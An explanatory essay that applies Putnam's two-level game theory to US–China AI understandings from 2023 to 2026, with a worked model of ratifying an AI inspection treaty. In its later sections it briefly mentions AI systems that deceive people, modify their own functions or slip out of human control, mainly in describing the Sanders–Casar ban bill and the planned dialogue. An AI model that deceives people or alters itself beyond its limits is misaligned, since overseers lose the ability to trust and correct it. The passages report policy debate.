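# Two-Level Games and the Domestic Politics of International AI Agreements

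## Two-level games and the AI agreements made so far

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and domestic actors at the same time. Robert Putnam named the idea in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), and political scientists have since applied it to trade, arms control and climate talks. A head of government who makes an agreement abroad still depends on people in parliament, ministries, the army or industry at home, who can approve the agreement, block it or quietly fail to carry it out. Since 2023, governments have also made agreements about advanced AI. Most of these are short, and several exist only as a few sentences in a summit statement.

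### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam began with the July 1978 Bonn summit of seven industrial democracies, whose economies were still recovering from the first oil shock. President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted the three largest, the United States, West Germany and Japan, to stimulate their economies together so that the others would grow too. German and Japanese officials objected that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt complained about American oil imports and the falling dollar. Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

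The leaders agreed to an exchange. Schmidt promised extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of gross national product. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth in Japan. Carter promised to remove price controls on American oil by the end of 1980, which would raise prices at home and discourage imports.

Each promise already had supporters inside the country that made it. In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry, along with the Social Democratic party and the trade unions, had argued privately for more stimulus, partly because elections were due in 1980. The Finance Ministry, the smaller party in the coalition, the business and banking community and the central bank's leaders opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant in public to the end. Only his closest advisers knew that he favoured the policy and was letting himself be pushed.

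In Japan, business groups, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency and some politicians of the governing party wanted expansion, and they used American pressure as an argument against the powerful Ministry of Finance. One Finance Ministry insider attributed the outcome 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed half and half. In Washington, economic officials favoured a tougher energy policy, but Carter's closest political aides opposed it even after the summit. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil.

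These supporters were a minority in all three governments, and before Bonn they were losing. Putnam concludes that they could not have won without foreign pressure, and that the pressure would have failed if nobody powerful in those countries had wanted the policies. He concedes that the first claim is hard to establish, since it depends on what would have happened without a summit.

Later events give the argument some support. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and the agreement contained no clause to protect them if he did nothing, so he could have kept the benefit and dropped his promise. Yet hardly anyone on either side of his administration's debate dismissed the Bonn pledge as irrelevant, and in April 1979 he chose to decontrol prices gradually by October 1981. This end date was about nine months later than he had promised,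 and it put the full effect safely after the 1980 election.

### Two levels, and a wide meaning of ratification

Putnam divides an international negotiation into two parts. Level I is the bargaining between governments, which leads to a tentative agreement. Level II is the domestic decision on whether to accept it. The chief negotiator, usually a head of government or a delegate, acts at both levels. In the basic model, the negotiator has no policy preferences and only wants a deal that people at home will accept. Putnam relaxes that assumption later in the article, as his account of Schmidt requires.

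In practice the two levels overlap. Negotiators consult domestic groups beforehand, try out terms on them during the talks, and sometimes abandon the talks because they expect a refusal at home. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations in the 1970s, recalled spending as much time bargaining with American industry, labour and members of Congress as with foreign governments.

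Putnam uses "ratification" much more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any domestic process, formal or informal, that is necessary to endorse an agreement or carry it out. This includes the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate, but also the cooperation of trade unions with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. If the unions refuse, ratification has failed, even though nobody has voted. Public opinion can also prevent ratification. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted their arms-for-hostages deal of the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

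Ratification does not have to be democratic either. In 1930 Japanese officials read their constitution as giving the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. The concept is broad enough to apply to a one-party state such as China. But an analyst who can count any agency, company or public mood as a ratifier can always find one to blame after a failure. A claim about ratification is informative only if it identifies who had to cooperate and what they could withhold.

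Putnam adds one formal condition, that both sides must ratify the identical agreement, so domestic actors can accept or reject it but cannot amend it without reopening the talks at Level I. A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary support in such a yes-or-no decision, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

Putnam objects to treating each state as a single actor with a single national interest, as much of the scholarship he was answering did. He points out that Germany's Finance Ministry and Economics Ministry wanted different things in 1978, and he proposes using "the state" as a plural noun. He also cites research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found top decision-makers divided in half of the international crises they studied.

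If a state is treated as a single actor, the explanation for a broken agreement is that the state preferred to break it. Putnam allows for another explanation, that the leader meant to keep the promise but could not win the necessary support at home. He called the two-level game a metaphor rather than a finished theory, and expected formal solutions to be difficult to derive.

### What governments have agreed on AI since 2023

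A treaty binds its parties in international law, and the US Constitution requires the Senate's consent to it. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding, and a president can make one alone. The six understandings described here are political commitments at most, and none needed a vote in any legislature. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but China took no part in negotiating it.

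The series starts with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to it. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response. The declaration does not limit any model or provide a way to check what anyone does.

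Later that month President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. Each government published its own account, and no second round followed before Biden left office. Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments recorded the point in their summaries of the meeting, but neither leader signed anything. This is the most exact of the US–China understandings on AI, because it concerns a single decision and specifies that humans must control it.

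During President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the United States and China agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), describes the results as a "consensus" between the presidents, a diplomatic term that creates no legal duty. An analysis published by Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, while *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

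Xi's return visit to Washington in September produced more definite wording. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House issued *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which differ slightly. The Americans called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese called it an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

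"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept to "AI" in its own passage. More seriously, Berkowitz also pointed out that neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

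The most recent understanding dates from 19 November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him stating two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that no "major" military operation should begin without a human involved. The first rule would cover even routine targeting and logistics, while the second would leave a great deal to machines, depending on what counts as major.

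The Chinese account does not settle the matter. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that the two sides had jointly decided to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, however, its Russian-language version, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. This general appeal by one leader is compatible with what Bessent announced, but it does not mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

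| Date | Understanding | Form | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint declaration, not binding | British government, as host |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks on AI | Meeting of officials, no joint text | Each government separately |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Leaders' affirmation, unsigned | Each government separately |
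| 13–15 May 2026 | New AI talks agreed at Beijing | Understanding between leaders | Announced around the state visit |
| 25–26 September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Parallel passages in two summit statements | White House, then the Chinese government |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Oral understanding between leaders | US Treasury Secretary, on television |

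Since 2024, American and Chinese leaders have mostly done without a common text, although Putnam's model requires both sides to ratify an identical agreement. He expected leaders to talk differently at home and abroad, and thought others would tolerate this up to a point, but he wrote that in the end "either energy prices rise or they don't". By that test, the quarrel over "SI" and "AI" is harmless. The two accounts of Shenzhen are a bigger problem, because American and Chinese officers who read only their own government's version would come away with different instructions.

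Level II had a role in these agreements even without votes. An incident channel is of little use unless security agencies and AI companies pass on what they know, and a rule about human involvement in military decisions depends on the commanders who write operating procedures. Their cooperation is ratification under Putnam's definition, and most of it has yet to happen for the 2026 understandings.

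### Whether the dialogue promised for November 2026 has met

As of 5 December 2026, neither government is known to have announced a November session of the dialogue. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This explains why both summit statements refer to the "next" exchange.

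The Chinese side had expected to work out the details in that exchange. A person involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The account's commentary reporting this, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"), lists several: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to do so.

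Bessent appeared to tie the dialogue to the leaders' meeting. In a 10 November speech, he said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after Trump and Xi met, the caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next session as scheduled for November. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. If neither is true, the date in both September statements has passed without a meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

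## The win-set: which agreements could be approved at home

A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no decision. It depends on what the ratifiers expect to happen without a deal, because they compare each agreement only with that outcome. A legislator who would have written a very different treaty still votes yes if this one is better than none. Putnam gives the example of Lynn Martin, a congresswoman who backed the American tax reform bill of 1986. She was worried about the bill but more worried about the existing tax code, and a perfect bill was not on offer.

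Every party must approve the same text, so a parliament that rewrites one clause has rejected the deal unless all the other parties accept the change. Legislatures sometimes attach reservations to a treaty, and Putnam concedes that this practice doesn't fit the rule well.

A leader may oppose an agreement that could be approved at home. In early 1987, European publics were readier than their leaders to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's "double-zero" proposal, which would have eliminated two classes of nuclear missile. An agreement inside the win-set may therefore never reach a vote, because the leader will not sign it.

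An opening position is also poor evidence of the win-set. Negotiators usually know their own domestic politics better than the other side does, which gives them a reason to understate what they could get approved. A delegate who announces on the first day that parliament would never accept foreign inspectors may be right, but may also be understating what parliament would accept.

### Preferences, coalitions and the cost of no agreement

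Putnam argues that the size of a win-set depends on domestic actors' preferences and coalitions, the institutions through which they decide, and the negotiators' strategies.

The less people would lose without an agreement, the smaller the win-set. Putnam therefore expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and to bargain harder over those they do make. People within a country also differ in how much they would lose if talks failed. A household with two incomes can afford a strike more easily than a household with one, and an international banker has more to lose from failed economic talks than a small-town barber.

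The idea comes from research on local budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget to voters, who can accept it or fall back on a level fixed by law. If the fallback already matches what the median voter wants, no larger budget can pass. If the fallback is close to zero, voters will approve far more than most of them would like, because otherwise they would have almost no service.

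Oregon later provided a test when it changed the fallback for school budgets. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy was often left with very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. School budgets differ greatly from diplomacy, but the choice has the same form, between a proposal and a fallback.

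Putnam distinguishes two forms of domestic disagreement. In one, called homogeneous conflict, everyone at home wants more of the same thing and disagrees only about how far to risk a breakdown in negotiations to get it. For example, an American arms negotiator was unlikely to hear complaints at home that a treaty cut Soviet missiles too deeply. Better terms then bring more votes, and hard-liners make agreement less likely.

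In a heterogeneous conflict, factions want different things. Putnam's example is the Versailles Treaty of 1919. Some of its American opponents thought it was too harsh on the defeated powers and others thought it was too lenient, so harsher reparations would have gained some votes and lost others.

Such a division can enlarge the win-set. Suppose two agreements, A and B, are possible and a simple majority decides. If 45 percent of the ratifiers would accept only A, 45 percent only B, and 10 percent either one, then each agreement has 55 percent support over no deal, and both are in the win-set. If 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent either one, A passes unanimously and B fails, so the more united country can approve fewer agreements.

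AI inspections could cause conflicts of both kinds. Most officials would presumably like to see more of the other country's laboratories while showing less of their own. But measures that reassure a defence ministry may threaten a company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible AI institutions, reports that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because firms feared losing trade secrets.

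The win-set also depends on who takes part in the domestic debate. Groups whose members would each lose a lot from an agreement tend to have special influence, and publicity can draw in people who care less about whether the talks fail. Putnam thinks publicity reduced both governments' flexibility in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, and he cites this as one reason diplomats value secrecy. President Woodrow Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, when he toured the United States in an unsuccessful attempt to rouse support for the Versailles Treaty.

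### Ratification rules

A higher voting threshold almost always shrinks the win-set. Putnam argues that the informal practice of seeking the broadest possible consensus also shrinks Japan's win-set. He adds that strong discipline in a governing party expands the win-set, because the leader can count on the party's votes.

Legislatures can make agreements easier to reach by changing the rules for approving them. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs practice called the American Selling Price, and Congress refused. A 1974 trade law then guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future trade agreements. It also set up committees that let industry representatives follow the talks, so that they would see the consequences of their demands.

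An additional ratification requirement does not always shrink the win-set. Ten EU member states planned referendums on the EU's constitutional treaty. Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, argue that the impact of such a referendum depends on when the government announces it, what the other ratification rules are, and what parliament and the voters want. If the voters would approve every treaty that parliament would approve, the referendum removes nothing from the win-set.

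### Side payments and linked issues

Negotiators can also try to enlarge a win-set. One method is the side payment, a benefit given in return for support on another matter. Carter's White House offered wavering senators inducements, such as public works projects, to vote for the Panama Canal Treaty. Foreign governments can also offer side payments, such as trade concessions.

Putnam judges a side payment by how much it improves the odds of ratification, not by its total value to the country. A concession on a product that matters to a committed free-trader in Congress is largely wasted, while a smaller one that wins over an undecided member may settle the vote. Since each negotiator wants the other to succeed at home, the two often cooperate in targeting concessions this way. Putnam suggested that counting how often governments do this would be a crucial test of his approach against theories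 that treat the state as a single actor.

Talks on several issues also allow trade-offs, such as giving way on citrus exports to get a better deal on beef. A government loses this flexibility if it lets each department fix the position on its own subject. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. The group with the strongest interest in a subject usually takes the most extreme position on it, and other countries will almost certainly reject a package of such positions.

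Putnam uses the term "synergistic linkage" for an exchange that domestic politics could not produce alone. For example, most ratifiers might oppose lifting controls on oil prices, but some of them would agree in return for more jobs in export industries. Those jobs depend on faster growth abroad, which no domestic bargain can deliver. A leader who persuades other governments to stimulate their economies can offer the jobs and win the vote. This changes nobody's preferences, but it gives the ratifiers an option they did not have before. Putnam considers synergistic linkage a crucial element of the 1978 Bonn agreement.

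### An inspection treaty in numbers

Suppose that a treaty on AI sets one number, x, for the intensity of inspection, from 0 to 100. Without an agreement, x is 0. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips fitted with a device that could prove how their owners had used them. The safeguards it proposes include a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand, and international staff stationed at production sites. A low x might stand for the registry alone and a high x for all three measures.

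One hundred legislators vote on the treaty. Their ideal points, the values of x they like best, are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each votes yes if the treaty's x is at least as close to their ideal as no agreement, which is x = 0. A legislator with ideal p therefore accepts any x up to 2p. For example, a legislator whose ideal is 34 accepts 68 but refuses 69.

If legislators are ranked from most to least supportive of inspection, the one whose vote is the last needed determines the highest x that can pass. If the rule requires 51 votes, that legislator has an ideal of 50, and the limit is 100. In general, a rule that requires k votes sets the limit at 2 × (101 − k).

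| Votes required | Ideal of the deciding legislator | Highest x that passes | Highest x if no agreement counts as −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 100 | 100 (top of the scale) |
| 60 | 41 | 82 | 92 |
| 67 | 34 | 68 | 78 |

A foreign partner that insists on at least 60 can make a deal under any of these rules, but the bargaining range shrinks from 60–100 under the 51-vote rule to 60–68 under the 67-vote rule. A partner that insists on at least 70 cannot make a deal under the 67-vote rule.

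At x = 70 the treaty gets 66 votes, one vote short of approval. The legislator with ideal 34 narrowly opposes it, being 36 points from the treaty and 34 points from no agreement, so a side payment worth two points to this legislator would be enough. The same side payment would not change the result if it went to the legislator with ideal 90, who is already voting yes, or to the one with ideal 10, for whom the treaty is 50 points worse than no agreement.

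Suppose that a serious AI incident makes the absence of a treaty look more dangerous, and that the no-agreement outcome falls to −10. This means that every legislator now places that outcome ten points further from their ideal than before, not that inspection can be negative. A legislator with ideal p accepts any x up to 2p + 10, so the limit under the 67-vote rule rises from 68 to 78. The partner that needs 70 can then get its deal without a side payment.

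In this version, nobody has come to like inspections more. But the limit would also rise to 78 if the incident had instead raised each legislator's ideal by five points and left the no-agreement outcome at 0. An observer who saw only that more legislators supported the treaty could not tell which change had occurred. The difference matters because fear of having no treaty may fade as people forget the incident, while a wish for stricter inspection may last longer.

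### What the example leaves out

First, the scale from 0 to 100 covers only one issue, while an actual treaty would also specify who the inspectors are, what they may copy, which military sites are exempt and what happens after a violation. A legislator might accept frequent inspections by a neutral agency but refuse a single visit by a rival's officials, and no position on the scale can express that preference. More issues also make predictions harder. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) cites work by Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins, who examined every possible arrangement of preferences in a simple two-level game and concluded that "anything is possible", meaning that a ratification requirement can have positive or negative effects.

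The example also assumes that both governments know every legislator's ideal. With that knowledge, they would never submit a treaty that was going to fail, but in practice they often guess badly. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. Small mistakes matter because the limit moves by two points for each point in the deciding legislator's ideal. If that ideal were 29 instead of 34, the 67-vote limit would be 58, and even the partner content with 60 would have no deal. Preferences may also change between signature and ratification. Biffi and Winkler use the term "volatile win-sets" for cases in which domestic opinion shifts so fast that a negotiator cannot reliably judge present or future support, and they connect this uncertainty with the declining number of new international economic agreements.

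The win-set shows what could pass, but the outcome also depends on who makes the proposals. Under the 51-vote rule, a partner able to make one final offer could demand x = 100 and get it, although the legislators in the middle want about half as much. Romer and Rosenthal attributed this power to the official who proposes the budget. If there is only one vote, this power depends on the fallback. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. When policies can vary in enough ways, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was.

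Ratifiers can look ahead as well. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that most models treat each offer as final, though a rejection often leads to new talks. In his model, ratifiers may refuse a treaty they prefer to the status quo because they expect a better one, and they can influence the result even if every possible agreement lies inside their win-set. Putnam had already suggested in a footnote that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition to the Versailles Treaty, may have been voting this way.

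### Whether the argument is circular

Critics can object that analysts identify win-sets only after the event, inferring that they overlapped if the talks succeeded and did not overlap if the talks failed. Used this way, the theory is compatible with any result. Putnam comes close to doing this when he discusses the talks between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands war of 1982. He notes that one capital or the other rejected several tentative agreements, and concludes that the win-sets did not overlap at all. The rejections are good evidence that those terms were unacceptable, but they do not prove that every other arrangement would have failed.

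He does say that a testable version would require a theory of who has power in domestic politics and what they want. Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis (1999) make a similar demand in *Explaining the Treaty of Amsterdam*, their study of the treaty that European governments negotiated in 1997. They warn that without a general theory of where national preferences come from, a scholar would merely be inventing an explanation afterwards.

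Hug and König measured preferences on the same treaty separately from its outcome. They used an opinion survey from March and April 1997, before the leaders met in June, to estimate what each party's supporters wanted. From these estimates and the ratification rule in each of the 15 member states, they identified the party whose votes would decide the matter in parliament. In Denmark, for example, parliament needed a five-sixths majority to avoid a referendum, and only 32 percent of the deciding party's supporters favoured giving foreigners the right to vote. They took the governments' own positions from a list compiled by a European Parliament task force.

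The draft covered 79 issues, and seven of the 15 governments were closer to the status quo than to the full draft. After the negotiators dropped 39 issues, all 15 governments were closer to the treaty than to the status quo. Most of the dropped issues were ones that many governments opposed. On new policy areas such as tourism and energy, 14 governments preferred the status quo, and the negotiators dropped eight of the nine proposals.

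This evidence could have turned out differently, but it has weaknesses. Hug and König had to treat all the issues as equally important, and the pattern of removals relates to the preferences of the governments, not those of the deciding parties in parliament. Their evidence that parliaments had a separate influence comes from a statistical comparison of only 15 governments' gains.

Another study of the same treaty, *EU intergovernmental conferences and domestic politics* (Thurner and Linhart, 2004), contradicted the theory. It measured preferences inside the national cabinets and found that a large joint win-set was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. Thurner and Linhart conclude that power and internal conflict mattered more than the size of the win-set, though the cabinets may have been the wrong ratifiers to examine. Either way, a prediction based on a measured win-set can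 turn out to be false, which can't happen when the win-set is inferred from the result. Case studies have not settled the question. The best-known collection, *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam), contains eleven, and Hug and König judge that they give the simple two-level hypothesis hardly any general support.

Independent evidence of the win-set should date from before the decision or come from records that the result could not have influenced. It has to identify the ratifiers and the voting rule, and indicate how the ratifiers would choose between a specific agreement and no agreement. Earlier votes on similar treaties, confidential surveys of legislators, internal government papers or a trial vote would help.

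There is little evidence of this kind on AI, since none of the understandings reached between the United States and China since 2023 went to a vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a detailed proposal for the two countries to lead a coalition that would stop AI capabilities from advancing towards superintelligence, with each country verifying compliance independently. No government has adopted the proposal, but that does not show that American or Chinese ratifiers would reject it.

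Public opinion surveys provide some independent evidence. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of hypothetical rules for AI in December 2025. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. But a win-set includes everything people would accept, not only what they like best. When respondents in all seven countries rated the proposals one at a time, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale on average, so a Chinese citizen who prefers national rules may still accept a treaty. The general public is also at most one of the ratifiers in China or the United States, and respondents chose between two sets of rules, not between a treaty and no treaty.

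## The United States: supporters and opponents of an AI agreement

A president can choose among several legal forms for an international agreement, and who must consent depends on the form. Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, but the Senate doesn't vote if the president adopts the same terms as a political commitment. The American win-set for an AI agreement is therefore larger for some forms than for others.

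### Legal forms and the votes they need

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which means 67 votes if all 100 take part. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties.

A congressional-executive agreement passes through both houses of Congress as ordinary legislation. Formally it needs only a simple majority in each, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. President Richard Nixon used this form in 1972 for the interim agreement that froze the numbers of American and Soviet missile launchers. A 1961 arms control law still bars the executive from limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation. Limits on military AI might fall under that rule, though lawyers could dispute whether software is an armament.

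A president can also make a sole executive agreement under the president's own constitutional powers. It binds the United States internationally, but it generally cannot override a statute or give the government new powers over private companies. A political commitment, like those on AI so far, does not legally bind the United States.

| Form | Votes needed | Republican senators needed from January 2027 if all Democrats agree | Example |
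|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | 11 | New START, 2010 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, usually with 60 senators to end debate | 4 | US–Soviet interim agreement on missiles, 1972 |
| Sole executive agreement | None | None | Algiers Accords with Iran, 1981 |
| Political commitment | None | None | Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 |

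Congress can still interfere with agreements that it never approved. Since 2011 its spending laws have barred NASA from using federal money for bilateral projects with China without special permission, and it could place a similar restriction on any agency that talks to China about AI. Stopping a determined president is harder. In 2015 Congress gave itself a vote on the nuclear deal with Iran, which was a political commitment. Fifty-eight senators wanted to proceed to a vote on rejecting the deal, but the other 42 were enough to block them, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 supporters.

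### Which AI measures need a law or money

Without new legislation, Trump could set up an incident hotline, exchange testing methods with China or order American commanders to keep humans involved in decisions. If American companies cooperate, he could also promise that they will test their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, but Fortune (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary.

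The administration unveiled an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies this way rather than regulating them. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

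Compelling a company that refused to take part, whether through compulsory testing, a licensing system or a general power to halt training, would probably require an act of Congress. So would routine visits by foreign inspectors to private laboratories. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress had to pass a separate law in 1998 on how international inspectors could enter American chemical plants. That law also allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which shows how much a legislature can weaken a treaty after its approval.

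Even a pause that the companies agreed among themselves could raise antitrust problems, because the law restricts agreements between competitors. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt to change the law for AI. An inspectorate would also need an annual appropriation for staff and equipment.

### What 67 votes demand: 1999 and 2010

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years. Democrats kept demanding action, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leaders offered them a vote at short notice. Supporters soon realised they would lose. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few conservatives insisted on going ahead.

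On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 51 against, with one voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it. Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to make sure they worked. The first objection would be stronger against a treaty on AI, because instruments in other countries can detect the tremor from a nuclear explosion, but a training run in a data centre produces no comparable signal.

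The Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus and 13 Republicans voted for it. Military leaders supported the treaty. American inspections of Russian missile bases had ended when the previous treaty expired a year earlier, so rejecting New START would have left the United States without inspectors there.

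President Barack Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had bargained hardest for this money, voted no, but both Republican senators from Tennessee, where one of those factories makes uranium parts, voted yes. This fits Putnam's view that a side payment should be judged by the votes it wins.

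An AI treaty would start without most of these advantages. No American inspectors work in Chinese AI laboratories today, so rejecting a treaty would not end any existing inspections. No one has yet identified an equivalent of the $85 billion to offer Republican senators.

### Democrats who want an agreement with China

On 23 September 2026, as Xi's visit to Washington approached, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on AI. In the passages quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the senators call for standards on developing and testing models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical verification that each side is complying.

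The senators argued that a race without safeguards would expose people in both countries to cyberattacks and other dangers. They compared the task to the nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, in which two hostile governments still agreed on ways to check each other. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They did not want stronger rules at home to wait for the talks.

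Some House Democrats took a similar position. A group including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera had written on 18 September to ask for sustained dialogue. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Some of the Democrats who wanted a safety agreement also took a hard line on China. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter on the same day that she joined the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, at a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Schumer was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips. Ben Ray Luján, another of the 17 signers, had joined an October 2025 letter in which Senate Democrats said that such chips should never be a bargaining chip. If Trump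 offered China chips in exchange for an AI agreement, he could lose the support of some of the senators who had asked him to seek one.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus in the House, wanted much more. Their bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. The bill would halt work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would require that department to work with the State Department towards international bans.

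Sanders mainly argued that AI leaders admit they are losing control and should therefore not be free to build more advanced systems. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi but did not endorse the ban, preferring a "more measured approach".

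### Members who want rules at home

Other proposals concern American companies and do not depend on China. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". In their letter to congressional leaders, the two senators wrote that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

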